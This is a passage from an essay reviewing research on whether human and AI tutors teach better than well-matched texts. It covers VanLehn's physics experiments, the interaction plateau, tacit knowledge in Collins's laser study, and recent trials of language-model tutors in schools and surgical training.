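Experiment 5 was a shorter version, with five problems and 84 novices. Overall, students with a human or computer tutor did not do significantly better than those who read the text. The researchers then split the students by their scores on the first test. Students in the weaker half who had a human tutor outscored the readers by 0.69 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference in the stronger half. The result for the weaker half comes from nine tutored students and eleven readers, and the test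 of whether the benefit of tutoring depended on starting scores fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.09).

### Material rewritten for novices

If tutoring helped the novices because the material was too hard for them, it should help less once the material is easier. For Experiments 6 and 7, the researchers therefore rewrote the course to cover only four problems and the few principles needed to solve them, and taught those principles beforehand in seven short lessons. They also gave students a fixed order for reasoning about a problem, from forces to acceleration to velocity to distance.

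The advantage of tutoring almost disappeared. Across 167 novices, the groups' adjusted multiple-choice averages ranged from 47% to 53%, and the students who had only read scored highest. The only significant difference was on a fill-in-the-blanks test, where students who used Why2-Atlas scored 54% and those who read the text and wrote answers scored 45%.

| Experiment | Students | Material written for | Tutor | Compared with | Result |
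| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Had studied physics | Their level | Human or computer | Matched text | No significant difference |
| 2 | Had studied physics | General readers | Computer | Textbook | Tutor ahead by 1.02 |
| 3 | Had studied physics | Their level | Computer | Matched text | No significant difference |
| 4 | Novices | A higher level | Human | Matched text | Tutor ahead by 0.80 (typed) and 1.64 (spoken) |
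| 5 | Novices | A higher level, shortened | Human or computer | Matched text | Human tutor ahead by 0.69, weaker half only |
| 6 and 7 | Novices | Their level | Computer | Matched text | Almost no difference |

Besides the change in level, the lack of human tutors in Experiments 6 and 7 could also explain this pattern. The researchers left out human tutors because they doubted that they could hold one to the same content as the text. Apart from the fill-in-the-blanks result, every significant advantage over a matched text came from a human tutor, so a skilled human might have helped the novices even with the easier material.

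Experiment 5 gives slight evidence that level matters with computer tutors too. Its weaker novices averaged 59% with Why2-Atlas, 62% with a human tutor and 46% with reading. But only seven of these novices used Why2-Atlas, and their lead over the readers was not significant.

### The zone of proximal development

VanLehn and colleagues explain their results with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a learner can do only with help from someone more capable. A tutor adds a lot when the material falls in the student's zone, but nothing when it is easy enough for the student to follow alone.

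On this account, the students who had taken physics could follow the original text without help, but the novices could not. The shortened material in Experiment 5 was easy enough for the stronger novices but not for the weaker ones, so only the weaker ones benefited from a tutor. Nearly everyone could follow the rewritten course.

The account fits the experiments that used a matched text, but partly because VanLehn and colleagues decided how hard each set of material was after seeing the scores, with no separate measure of difficulty. The rewritten course came closest to a real test, since they made it easier on purpose and tutoring's advantage shrank. The idea of a zone also implies that some material is too hard to learn even with a tutor, but none of the experiments tested material that hard.

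VanLehn and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why a tutor helps more when the material is hard. The tutor may supply background that the text assumes, such as analyzing horizontal and vertical motion separately. Readers may skip difficult steps, which is harder to do when a tutor is waiting for an answer. Or students may learn more from attempting a step and being corrected than from reading it, even carefully. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

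### Earlier comparisons of tutors and text

Before these experiments, the evidence was divided. VanLehn and colleagues found six studies or groups of studies that supported the interaction hypothesis, seven that did not and two with unclear results. They noticed that tutoring was usually more effective when the control group only read or listened, and usually equally effective when the control group also answered questions or solved problems.

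Evens and Michael ran two experiments on teaching heart physiology that illustrate the pattern. In one, students learned to predict how medical events would affect the heart and circulation. Those with expert human tutors did better than those who read a text the tutors had written. In the other, students made predictions in two computer programs, both of which marked the predictions right or wrong. One program discussed mistakes with the student and the other printed an explanation, and students learned equally well from both.

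Preschool children learned to assemble a block puzzle better from a tutor who adjusted the amount of help than from one who only demonstrated. College students learning about lenses gained more from a tutor than from a lecture by the same person. But in a study by Katz and colleagues, physics students who wrote a paragraph and then studied a model answer learned as much as students who discussed their paragraphs with an expert. Chi and colleagues (2001) found that training tutors to talk less and ask more did not improve their students' results.

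In one study that went against the pattern, Craig and colleagues had a computer tutor deliver everything it might say as a lecture. Students who watched the lecture learned as much as students who were tutored. When the researchers added probing questions to the lecture, students who watched it learned more than the tutored students did, even though they never answered the questions.

Two of VanLehn and colleagues' own results don't fit the pattern. The novices in Experiment 4 answered questions as they read but still did much worse than the tutored students, while the readers in Experiment 6 who wrote nothing did as well as everyone else. Few earlier researchers had carefully matched the content of the tutoring and the reading. A textbook that is too hard or only loosely related to the test will make tutoring look more effective than it is, so some of the apparent benefit of conversation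 may have come from better material.

### What the experiments mean for premise 2

Experiment 4 is strong evidence against premise 2, the claim that integrating public information adds no ability. The novices had every point they needed in writing, but they still learned much more with a tutor.

A defender of premise 2 could object that the tutor probably added background that the text left out. This would be a serious problem for the interaction hypothesis, which requires the tutor and the text to cover the same content. It matters less here, because that background is in any introductory physics book. A large part of integration is noticing which piece a particular student is missing and supplying it at the right moment.

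A better objection is that the readers had little access to public information. They couldn't look anything up, or even go back to the ten-page introduction. With a library or a search engine, some of them would have closed the gap without a tutor. Experiment 4 therefore shows that a tutor can be more useful than a single fixed text that is too advanced for its reader, but not how much more useful the same tutor would be than the internet for a determined novice.

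The ties in the other experiments don't support premise 2, because a matched text is itself a product of integration. To choose and analyze their problems, the researchers studied handwritten solutions from 120 students and four experts, as well as transcripts of tutoring sessions. They then wrote lessons that dealt with the likely mistakes one by one. Students learned nothing measurable from the textbook, which explained the same physics, but learned as much from the matched text as from physics professors. The comparison is imperfect because it spans two experiments, and only the readers of the matched text wrote answers. Still, it suggests that integration can add a great deal without any conversation.

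How much a tutor adds depends on what the person would otherwise be reading. People can expect more from a tutor if their only other sources were written for specialists than if they already have a clear text written for their level and about their exact problem. A commenter guessed in 2023 that anyone able to follow a model's help could do without it. That is roughly right about the students in Experiment 1, who did as well by reading. It is wrong about the novices in Experiment 4, who could follow the tutor but got much less from the text.

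All of this evidence comes from a few hours of instruction in one subject, Newtonian physics. The subject is unusual because nearly everyone starts with firm, mistaken beliefs about it, and its principles are few enough for researchers to list them all. Writing a matched text is much harder when the relevant knowledge is scattered and nobody knows in advance what a learner will ask.

### Texts adapted by AI

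Human authors can't write a separate text for every reader, but a language model can rewrite an existing one in seconds. If a good static text can do much of a tutor's work, a model might help people learn without tutoring them.

The largest test of this idea so far is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, all at Google, gave 4,563 adults short passages on subjects they had no educational background in. Some saw the originals, some saw versions simplified by Google's Gemini models, and some saw both. The simplified versions were checked automatically to make sure nothing important had been lost or added. Everyone then answered multiple-choice questions.

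Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for excerpts from biomedical research papers, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. Simplification also tended to help most on the questions that readers of the originals found hardest. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from fixing a mismatch between the text's difficulty and the reader's level. Readers had no conversation about the passages, and the simplified versions were not tailored to individuals. The questions tested only whether people understood a short passage, not whether they could use what they had read.

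Google has also tested a more ambitious system, Learn Your Way, which turns a textbook chapter into a personalized lesson. According to *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), a technical report by Google's LearnLM team, the student enters a school grade and an interest. Gemini then rewrites the chapter for that grade and replaces some of the examples to match the interest, so Newton's third law might be illustrated with basketball or art. The system also adds quizzes, slides, an audio lesson and a diagram of the main ideas. Education experts who compared the lessons with the original chapters rated the lessons highly for accuracy and coverage.

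*An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which sixty high school students from the Chicago area studied a chapter on the adolescent brain. Half used the platform, Learn Your Way, and half read a PDF of the ordinary chapter. On a test immediately afterwards, the Learn Your Way group averaged 9.2 out of 12 and the PDF group averaged 8.2. On a short follow-up test at least three days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

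Those results are promising but tentative. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the direction they predicted, and got *p*-values of about 0.03. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.06, just short of significance. The Learn Your Way students also studied for 31 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the PDF group. A statistical check found no sign that study time explained the scores, but 60 students are too few for that check to be conclusive.

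The trial also provides little evidence about level mismatch. Heldreth and colleagues excluded students who did very badly or very well on a reading test, so the weakest readers, who might have gained most from a simpler text, did not take part. Every student in the Learn Your Way group also took quizzes with feedback, while the PDF group had none. The quizzes alone might account for the result, as quizzes did for much of Bloom's two-sigma effect. The LearnLM team acknowledges that it can't tell which parts of the system helped.

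Evidence on personalization alone is mixed. *Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format* (2026) describes an experiment in which Do and colleagues gave 180 university students either a textbook chapter or an AI-generated podcast. Podcasts tailored to each student's major and interests improved learning in some subjects but not in others. Heldreth and colleagues cite a study of a vocabulary app in which personalized AI-written stories motivated students more but did not help them learn more words.

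Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested the effects of personalized explanation and conversation separately. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write a simple equation for the length of a fence, and had them practice on three similar problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer and another also saw a standard explanation. A third group got the standard explanation and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from a language model about what they had done wrong. The fourth group discussed their mistakes with the same model, which had the standard explanation and was told to ask guiding questions without giving the answer.

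The people who discussed their mistakes scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on questions like the ones they had practiced. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and they did no better on two questions that went beyond the practice problems. They also spent about 13 minutes on the practice, compared with 7 for the others, who could have used the extra time to try more problems. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the result.

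The personalized explanations did not help detectably more than the standard one. This fits the physics experiments, because the standard explanation already addressed the exact problem the person had just attempted, which left little for a personalized version to add. More surprisingly, participants who got explanations or tutoring did not reliably do better than those who saw only the correct answer, although they rated their feedback as more helpful.

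## What a tutor supplies besides explanation

In Asher and colleagues' experiment, adding explanations to the correct answers made little difference, so some of the benefit of tutoring probably comes from other things tutors do. Tutors choose what a student works on, find mistakes, respond to each step, set practice and keep the student working. A book can do some of this, and a chatbot that only answers questions leaves much of it to the user.

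### Computer tutors and the interaction plateau

In 2011 Kurt VanLehn, who had led the seven physics experiments, reviewed studies comparing human tutors, computer tutors and instruction with the same content but no tutor. Some of the computer tutors were intelligent tutoring systems, which follow a student's work on a problem and give hints and feedback along the way. Many researchers believed that human tutoring had an effect of about 2.0 standard deviations, intelligent tutoring systems about 1.0 and simpler programs about 0.3. VanLehn found average effects of 0.79 for human tutors and 0.76 for the most effective type of tutoring system.

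He sorted the programs by how much reasoning a student must do between one response and the next. A talk he gave that year, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011), includes a problem about a basket of apples in which 40% have worms and, independently, 25% are rotten inside. The student must find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, which is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. A student who works out the chance of a worm *and* rot gets 10%.

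- An answer-based program marks the 10% wrong, and the student has to find the mistake.
- A step-based program checks each line, so it flags the expression for "worm and rot" as soon as the student enters it.
- A substep-based program can also discuss the reasoning between two lines in typed conversation.
- A human tutor can step in anywhere. In VanLehn's example the tutor says "Almost. Check your 'rot'", and the student corrects the line.

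| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-based program against no tutor | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based program against no tutor | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based program against no tutor | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor against no tutor | 10 | 0.79 |
| Substep-based against step-based program | 11 | 0.16 |
| Human tutor against step-based program | 10 | 0.21 |
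| Human tutor against substep-based program | 5 | −0.12 |

VanLehn concluded that learning increases as programs go from checking answers to checking steps and then levels off, a pattern called the interaction plateau. *Interaction plateau*, a page from the learning research center LearnLab, suggests this happens because good instructors put the steps close enough together that most students can eventually get from one to the next by themselves, so discussing the reasoning in between adds nothing. The claim applies only to tasks with many steps and to students who get the same content.

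The plateau may slope gently upward. Human tutors beat step-based programs by 0.21 on average in direct comparisons, although only three of the ten differences were statistically significant. Direct comparisons are more trustworthy than the first four rows of the table, which come from different experiments with different tests. In those rows, substep-based programs are far behind step-based ones, but they were slightly ahead when researchers compared the two directly.

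The measured benefit also depends on the type of test. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) cites Kulik and Fletcher's finding that tutoring systems raised scores by 0.73 standard deviations on tests written by researchers but only 0.13 on standardized tests. Both figures are lower than those for human tutors in the 1982 meta-analysis, so human tutors may have a small advantage.

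For nine weeks in 2011, Olney and colleagues had 34 tenth graders alternate between a human tutor who knew biology and Guru, a talking program that the researchers had modeled on expert tutors. Compared with topics that the students had covered only in class, Guru raised scores by 0.71 and the human tutors by 0.66. On later tests, the effects were 0.36 and 0.39. The tutoring came on top of ordinary lessons, so extra time may explain part of the gain, but it can't explain why the program and the humans produced similar gains.

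VanLehn's group used Andes, a step-based program for physics homework, to test the effect of conversation alone. When a student made a conceptual error, one version displayed about a paragraph of explanation, and the other taught the same content through typed dialogue. In the three experiments that controlled the content properly, the dialogue had no significant advantage, and in one the text did slightly better. However, each experiment had only 12 to 26 students, so only a very large benefit would have been detectable.

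A text can sometimes reach the plateau too. VanLehn counted the matched text from the physics experiments as a step-based tutor, because students wrote an answer and then read about every step it should have contained. This classification is generous, since nothing checked their answers, and LearnLab concedes that sorting older studies this way "may seem a bit forced". But it means some of the evidence for the plateau is also evidence that a good text with exercises can match a tutor.

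### Choosing the work and finding mistakes

Tutors tailor the choice of work to each student less than one might expect. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reports that students often bring their own homework, and that otherwise the tutor follows a standard sequence from easy to hard, typically moving on after two or three correct answers. A textbook with exercises ordered by difficulty can supply the same sequence, and a reader with an answer key can use the same rule to decide when to move on.

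Someone with no course to follow has to work out what to read, in what order, and what to skip. These studies do not measure the value of help with these choices, because a school had usually decided what the students should learn before the tutor arrived.

Making students follow a problem-solving method could help them a lot, judging by Pyrenees, a program that VanLehn describes. It had students solve probability problems by starting with the quantity they wanted, choosing a principle that contained it, writing the equation, and repeating the process for any new unknowns. Students who used Pyrenees scored 1.17 standard deviations higher than students who used Andes, which taught no method. When both groups went on to learn physics with Andes, the Pyrenees students finished 1.28 standard deviations ahead. A book could explain the method in a paragraph, but Pyrenees also made students use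 it.

Human tutors are good at noticing that something is wrong but poor at working out why. In one study that VanLehn cites, tutors followed up 95% of the errors that students didn't immediately catch themselves. But tutors rarely ask questions that would reveal a misconception, and detailed information about a student's misconceptions did not make them more effective. Telling them which correct ideas the student lacked did help. Tutors did no better with students they had worked with for a long time.

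A text can include common mistakes, as the matched physics text did, but it can't identify which ones a reader has made, and readers often can't either. In another study that VanLehn cites, the weaker learners mostly assumed that they understood. 15% of their comments on their own understanding were negative, compared with 45% of the better learners' comments.

Any source of help that depends on the user asking questions is limited when the user asks few of them. Even medical students in a high-stakes physiology course asked their tutors only about three substantial questions an hour. People may ask a chatbot more, since they don't have to worry about looking foolish, but they still have to notice that they are confused.

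### Feedback, practice and persistence

VanLehn reviewed about 20 studies of why human tutors are effective and found strong evidence only for hints and feedback. The evidence for detailed diagnosis, personalized choice of tasks and motivation was weak.

*Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment with a computer tutor for the programming language Lisp. Students who got feedback on their errors generally did better on the final test than students who got none. Immediate feedback halved the time students needed to reach the required standard but did not necessarily raise their final scores.

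A book's answer key lets readers check their answers, and its worked solutions let them check their steps, if they try the problem first and compare honestly. Older tutoring systems were limited because experts had to list the expected steps in advance. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) explains that a program could check the argument of an essay on why the sky is blue, but could help only with the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular. A language model can comment on almost anything a user types, but no expert has checked its comments beforehand.

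Practice matters because students "rarely master a concept or skill from just an explanation", as VanLehn puts it. They have to make sense of an idea, then learn the unusual cases, then become fast and reliable. Reddig (2026) found that two new versions of a tutoring program improved course grades mainly because students completed more problems. A textbook can include problems, but many readers will skip them.

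Keeping students at work may be the most important thing a tutor does outside the laboratory. VanLehn calls engagement arguably the most important factor in whether students succeed in classrooms. It is less clear how tutors keep students engaged. Praise, for example, slightly lowered performance in a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments on feedback (*d* = −0.17). Participants in laboratory studies almost always do the tasks they are given, so a study that finds a tutor and a text equally effective is poor evidence about readers who would have given up at home.

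### How much explanation adds

Olney and colleagues report similar median effects for child tutors (0.40) and adult tutors (0.38) across several meta-analyses. In one of these, trained tutors had an effect of 0.41 and untrained tutors 0.36. If skillful explanation produced most of the benefit, trained adults should be much better tutors than children. Adults and children may have taught different material to different students, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a large benefit from expertise in explaining unlikely.

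Chi and colleagues tested explanation more directly. Eleven tutors each taught an eighth grader about the human circulatory system, using a text the student read one sentence at a time. The tutors made an average of 327 explanatory statements per session, while the students asked 14 questions. On about a third of the sentences, the tutor started explaining as soon as the sentence appeared.

A week later, the same tutors taught eleven other students. This time Chi and colleagues told them not to explain or give feedback, but to use prompts such as "What do you think?" Explanatory statements fell to 7 per session, and feedback comments fell from 94 to 44. The students talked almost twice as much as the first group in sessions of the same length.

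Both groups learned about equally well. On the four types of test question, the students whose tutors explained got 64%, 45%, 35% and 31% right, and the students whose tutors only prompted got 65%, 46%, 33% and 41%. None of the differences was significant. With eleven students per group, however, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations more than half the time. The tutors also had an extra session of experience when they taught the second group.

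The experiment removed the tutors' explanations, but the students still had the text, which explained the subject. The tutors' prompts also often contained hints, as when a tutor asked what the student would expect to be "passed back and forth". And the experiment had no group that only read the text. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical text, students prompted to explain each sentence scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than students who read it twice. That is about as large as the average effect of tutoring, and the prompts were mostly generic ones that could be printed in a book.

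Telling people something is a good way to pass on a particular answer, even if it does little for their broader understanding. In the first group, nine tutors happened to give away answers to some test questions. Their students in that group earned 75% of the points on those questions, compared with 44% for the same tutors' students in the second group.

The timing of help may matter more than its content. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, analyzed recordings of two experienced tutors helping college students with physics problems. They identified principles that a student had failed to use on a first test, and checked whether the student used them on a second test after the tutoring. For four of the principles, the results depended heavily on whether the student had reached an impasse, meaning that the student got stuck,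 made an error or was unsure:

| What happened during tutoring | Cases | Student learned the principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student reached an impasse | 62 | 33 (53%) |
| Tutor applied the principle first | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Student applied it without difficulty | 19 | 2 (11%) |

When students weren't at an impasse, they seldom learned the principle, whatever the tutor explained. When they were, explanations were sometimes linked to learning, depending on the principle. For the principle about slowing objects, students learned more often if the tutor stated the general rule. For an equation of motion, they learned less often if the tutor derived it mathematically. VanLehn and colleagues also tested whether explanations worked better at an impasse for two of the principles and found no evidence that they did, though they had few cases. Learning is much more clearly linked to impasses than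 to explanations. But the link to impasses is only a correlation, and most of the students who applied a principle without difficulty were working on a problem whose wording revealed the answer.

In research on worked examples, where students study problems that someone has already solved, adding explanations has also brought minimal benefit on average. The explanations help more with understanding concepts than with carrying out procedures, and they aren't necessarily better than asking students to explain the examples themselves. This may be partly because people think less when someone else does the explaining. Schworm and Renkl, in *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, found that learners explained less to themselves when they were given explanations.

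Explanation is one part of why tutoring works, and often not the largest. A system that only explains better than a textbook may therefore achieve only part of what a tutor does, though it can still help novices whose textbook is too advanced. Prompts are little use to a student who doesn't know enough to respond to them, and VanLehn and colleagues suggest that tutors should explain when a student has tried and failed.

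### Skill that nobody has written down

All of these experiments taught material that can be written down. But tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to put into words. Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea to the study of science, and lists biological procedures among the areas where researchers have since shown its influence.

In a famous study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was fairly small and cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

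Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Even then, many first attempts failed. When a laser didn't work, its builders knew that something was wrong but not where, like a student using an answer-based program.

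In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser's circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the top electrode. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench, but the connecting wire would then be too long and the laser wouldn't work. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

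This knowledge was tacit only because nobody had thought to write it down. It fits in one sentence, which is now in print, so a language model could pass it on. Other obstacles were unrelated to unspoken skill. Some scientists deliberately held details back, and one at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors got answers to their questions but had to know what to ask.

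Sometimes the experts were wrong about what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with pieces of aluminum banister rail.

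Collins's laser study shows that experienced physicists can fail with the published literature in front of them, which is evidence against the idea that public information is enough by itself. Collins goes further, arguing that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state, and that acquiring them is more like learning a language than collecting facts. The study doesn't establish this, because many of the obstacles he describes could have been put into words.

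The study's implications for typed advice are less clear. Telephone calls helped, so people could convey some of the missing knowledge in conversation, but Collins doesn't report how anyone would have done with calls alone. The people answering had also built working lasers, and Collins later reported that no one succeeded with help from a middleman who hadn't. A language model has never built anything, though it may have been trained on the written advice of many people who have. It also depends on what the user reports. A physicist who didn't know the capacitor's position mattered would have no reason to mention it, though a photograph might reveal the problem.

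The TEA laser was also new, and even its inventors didn't fully understand it. For an older technique, people have had years to discover what matters and write it down. By the time Collins published his study, an unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

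## Trials of AI tutors

In randomized trials published since 2024, mostly of school mathematics, students with tutors built on language models have usually learned more than students without them. Most gains are modest, from less than 0.1 standard deviations over a school year to nearly 0.3 after a single session.

Few of these trials test premise 2, the claim that integrating public information adds no ability. AI tutors usually come with other things that help students learn, such as extra practice, instant marking and a supervising teacher. How much a trial shows about the effect of explanation depends mainly on what the control group had instead.

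### Compared with classroom teaching

The best-known trial took place in a Harvard physics course, where Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues built a tutor called PS2 Pal. They published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarizes them. Each student had one lesson in class and one with the tutor, in random order. On a test immediately after each lesson, students had gained roughly twice as much from the tutor as from the class.

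The class was a demanding comparison. Kestin doesn't give traditional lectures, according to KQED. Students first work on problems together while he gives feedback, and explanations come later. Students using PS2 Pal worked on the same activities. Kestin gave the program the feedback notes he had prepared for class and instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. In the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller calls the result "shocking, and super exciting" because the course was already very well taught.

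Both lessons covered the same material, so extra content can't explain the result. But the "twice as much" figure comes from a short test on a single lesson, taken minutes after it ended, and tests that narrow tend to produce large effects.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and the organization Fab AI, describes a much longer trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, teachers built about half of their math lessons around Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks questions and mostly avoids giving solutions. Students in these lessons outscored the control group by 0.258 standard deviations (*p* = 0.029).

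Teachers designed the lessons, led class discussions and helped pairs of students as they worked, according to Ghahramani (2026) in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. They also used Gemini to prepare, and some found new ways to explain familiar topics such as fractions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better teaching. Students who started with stronger math skills gained the most, the opposite of what researchers have often found with human tutors.

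Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial of Rori, a math tutor that students use through WhatsApp. Two sessions a week at schools in Ghana raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

### Compared with practice software

In 2023, the nonprofit Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor using OpenAI's GPT-4, to accompany its online exercises and videos. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. They believe this is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools.

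The students were behind in math and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which gave hints and questions but not answers. The other grades kept their usual small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, practice software without conversational AI.

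Over a school year, the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more on MAP, a standardized test the district gives three times a year. In the second year alone, they gained 0.08 more. The yearly average for the whole trial is only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10), though the main analysis, which measured gains within each term, found a significant effect.

Oreopoulos and Low also report a larger figure, 0.14, for a full year of active participation. Many students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, but the researchers kept them in the averages. In the second year, students assigned to Khanmigo were enrolled in the sessions for about 61% of their time in the study, and dividing the effect of 0.084 by 0.61 gives 0.14. This is the effect of staying in the sessions all year, not of actively using the AI all year, because students spent most of their session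 time on exercises.

The gains are close to what Khan Academy seems to produce without AI. Oreopoulos and Low calculate that scores rose by 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, Eames and colleagues estimated 0.0047 per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their practice time best. The AI may have added a little, because they also found that weaker students gain less per hour, and the Tennessee students were all behind. But close supervision could explain the difference equally well.

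The MAP scores also determined which exercises each student got, so the practice matched the test unusually closely. Tennessee's state exam has no such connection to Khan Academy, so its results would be a useful check, but the researchers have not added them yet.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that personalized only the practice. For five months in 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took an online course in Python programming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the practice problems, and teaching assistants edited them. All the students could ask the same chatbot for help, and it had instructions not to give answers until they had made a serious effort.

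Half the students got the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose how difficult the next problem should be:

1. It estimated the student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling.
2. After each problem, it updated these estimates, using a language model's judgments of the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot.
3. It simulated many possible sequences of problems and chose the first problem from the most promising one.

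On a written exam without devices, the students with personalized practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Among the 770 students in the analysis, beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group spent more time on them and used the chatbot more to understand and less to get answers. This result is a useful addition because VanLehn's review found only weak evidence that human tutors help by choosing tasks for each student. The trial did not measure the value of the chatbot's explanations, since both groups had access to them.

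Chung and colleagues equate their effect of 0.15 with six to nine months of schooling. Ghahramani equates 0.258 with 1.2 to 1.7 years, whereas Steinberg, writing about American tutoring, equates 0.29 with four months. Such conversions divide the effect by what students normally learn in a year, which varies widely between countries, ages and tests, so the effect sizes are a safer basis for comparison.

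### Compared with human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. The students answered multiple-choice math questions on Eedi's platform and got help if they got the first question on a topic wrong. Eedi had linked each wrong option to a misconception, so the platform could identify the student's likely mistake.

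The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint about the mistake and 74 to discuss it in a typed chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor and LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human review |
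| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM and by humans did about equally well on the topic being tutored. On the next topic, LearnLM's students were ahead by 5.5 percentage points, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations if ability follows a bell curve. The plausible range is from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, so LearnLM was probably at least as good as the human tutors, but its lead is uncertain.

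The tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts and approved 74.4% of them unchanged. Their most common reason for changing a draft was to adjust the pace, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had run out of patience. One tutor recalled that frustrated students "lost complete interest in the question". The results therefore show how LearnLM performed with an experienced teacher, and it might have done worse alone.

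A language model can also help the tutor instead of the student. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which Wang and colleagues gave human tutors suggestions from a model during their sessions. The share of students who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained the most.

In 2026 Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial, with 1,525 students at ten schools over 12 weeks. Eedi's *Launched* describes four groups: one gets exercises and recorded videos, one gets a human tutor, and two get different versions of an AI tutor whose messages a human again checks. One version of the AI tutor also gets information about the student's past performance and misconceptions (Brazão, 2026, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*). Comparing the two AI groups' scores on a standardized test should show how much this information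 adds. Eedi planned to release the results in summer 2026, but they do not appear to be public yet.

### Teaching a manual skill

Researchers have also compared AI tutors with human experts in simulated surgery. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial by Fazlollahi and colleagues, appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Medical students practiced on a simulator and then had to remove a realistic simulated tumor. The trial reported that feedback from the AI tutor, a program called the Virtual Operative Assistant, improved their performance both in practice and on the tumor.

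*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 23 students had an AI tutor, 24 had a human expert and 23 taught themselves. The students with the AI tutor got better performance scores than those with the human expert. The review also covers a larger trial by Sun and colleagues, in which 41 students with a different AI tutor did about as well as 41 with a human tutor.

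*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of four studies with 268 participants, found that experts rated the work of AI-tutored students slightly higher, by 0.20 points on their rating scale. It rates the certainty of this evidence as low. The AI-tutored students also reported more mental strain from how the program presented its instruction.

These trials show that a program can teach a manual skill, but the Virtual Operative Assistant had information that a chatbot normally lacks. The simulator measured how the student operated, and the program based its feedback on those measurements, so it could respond to errors the student hadn't noticed and couldn't have described.

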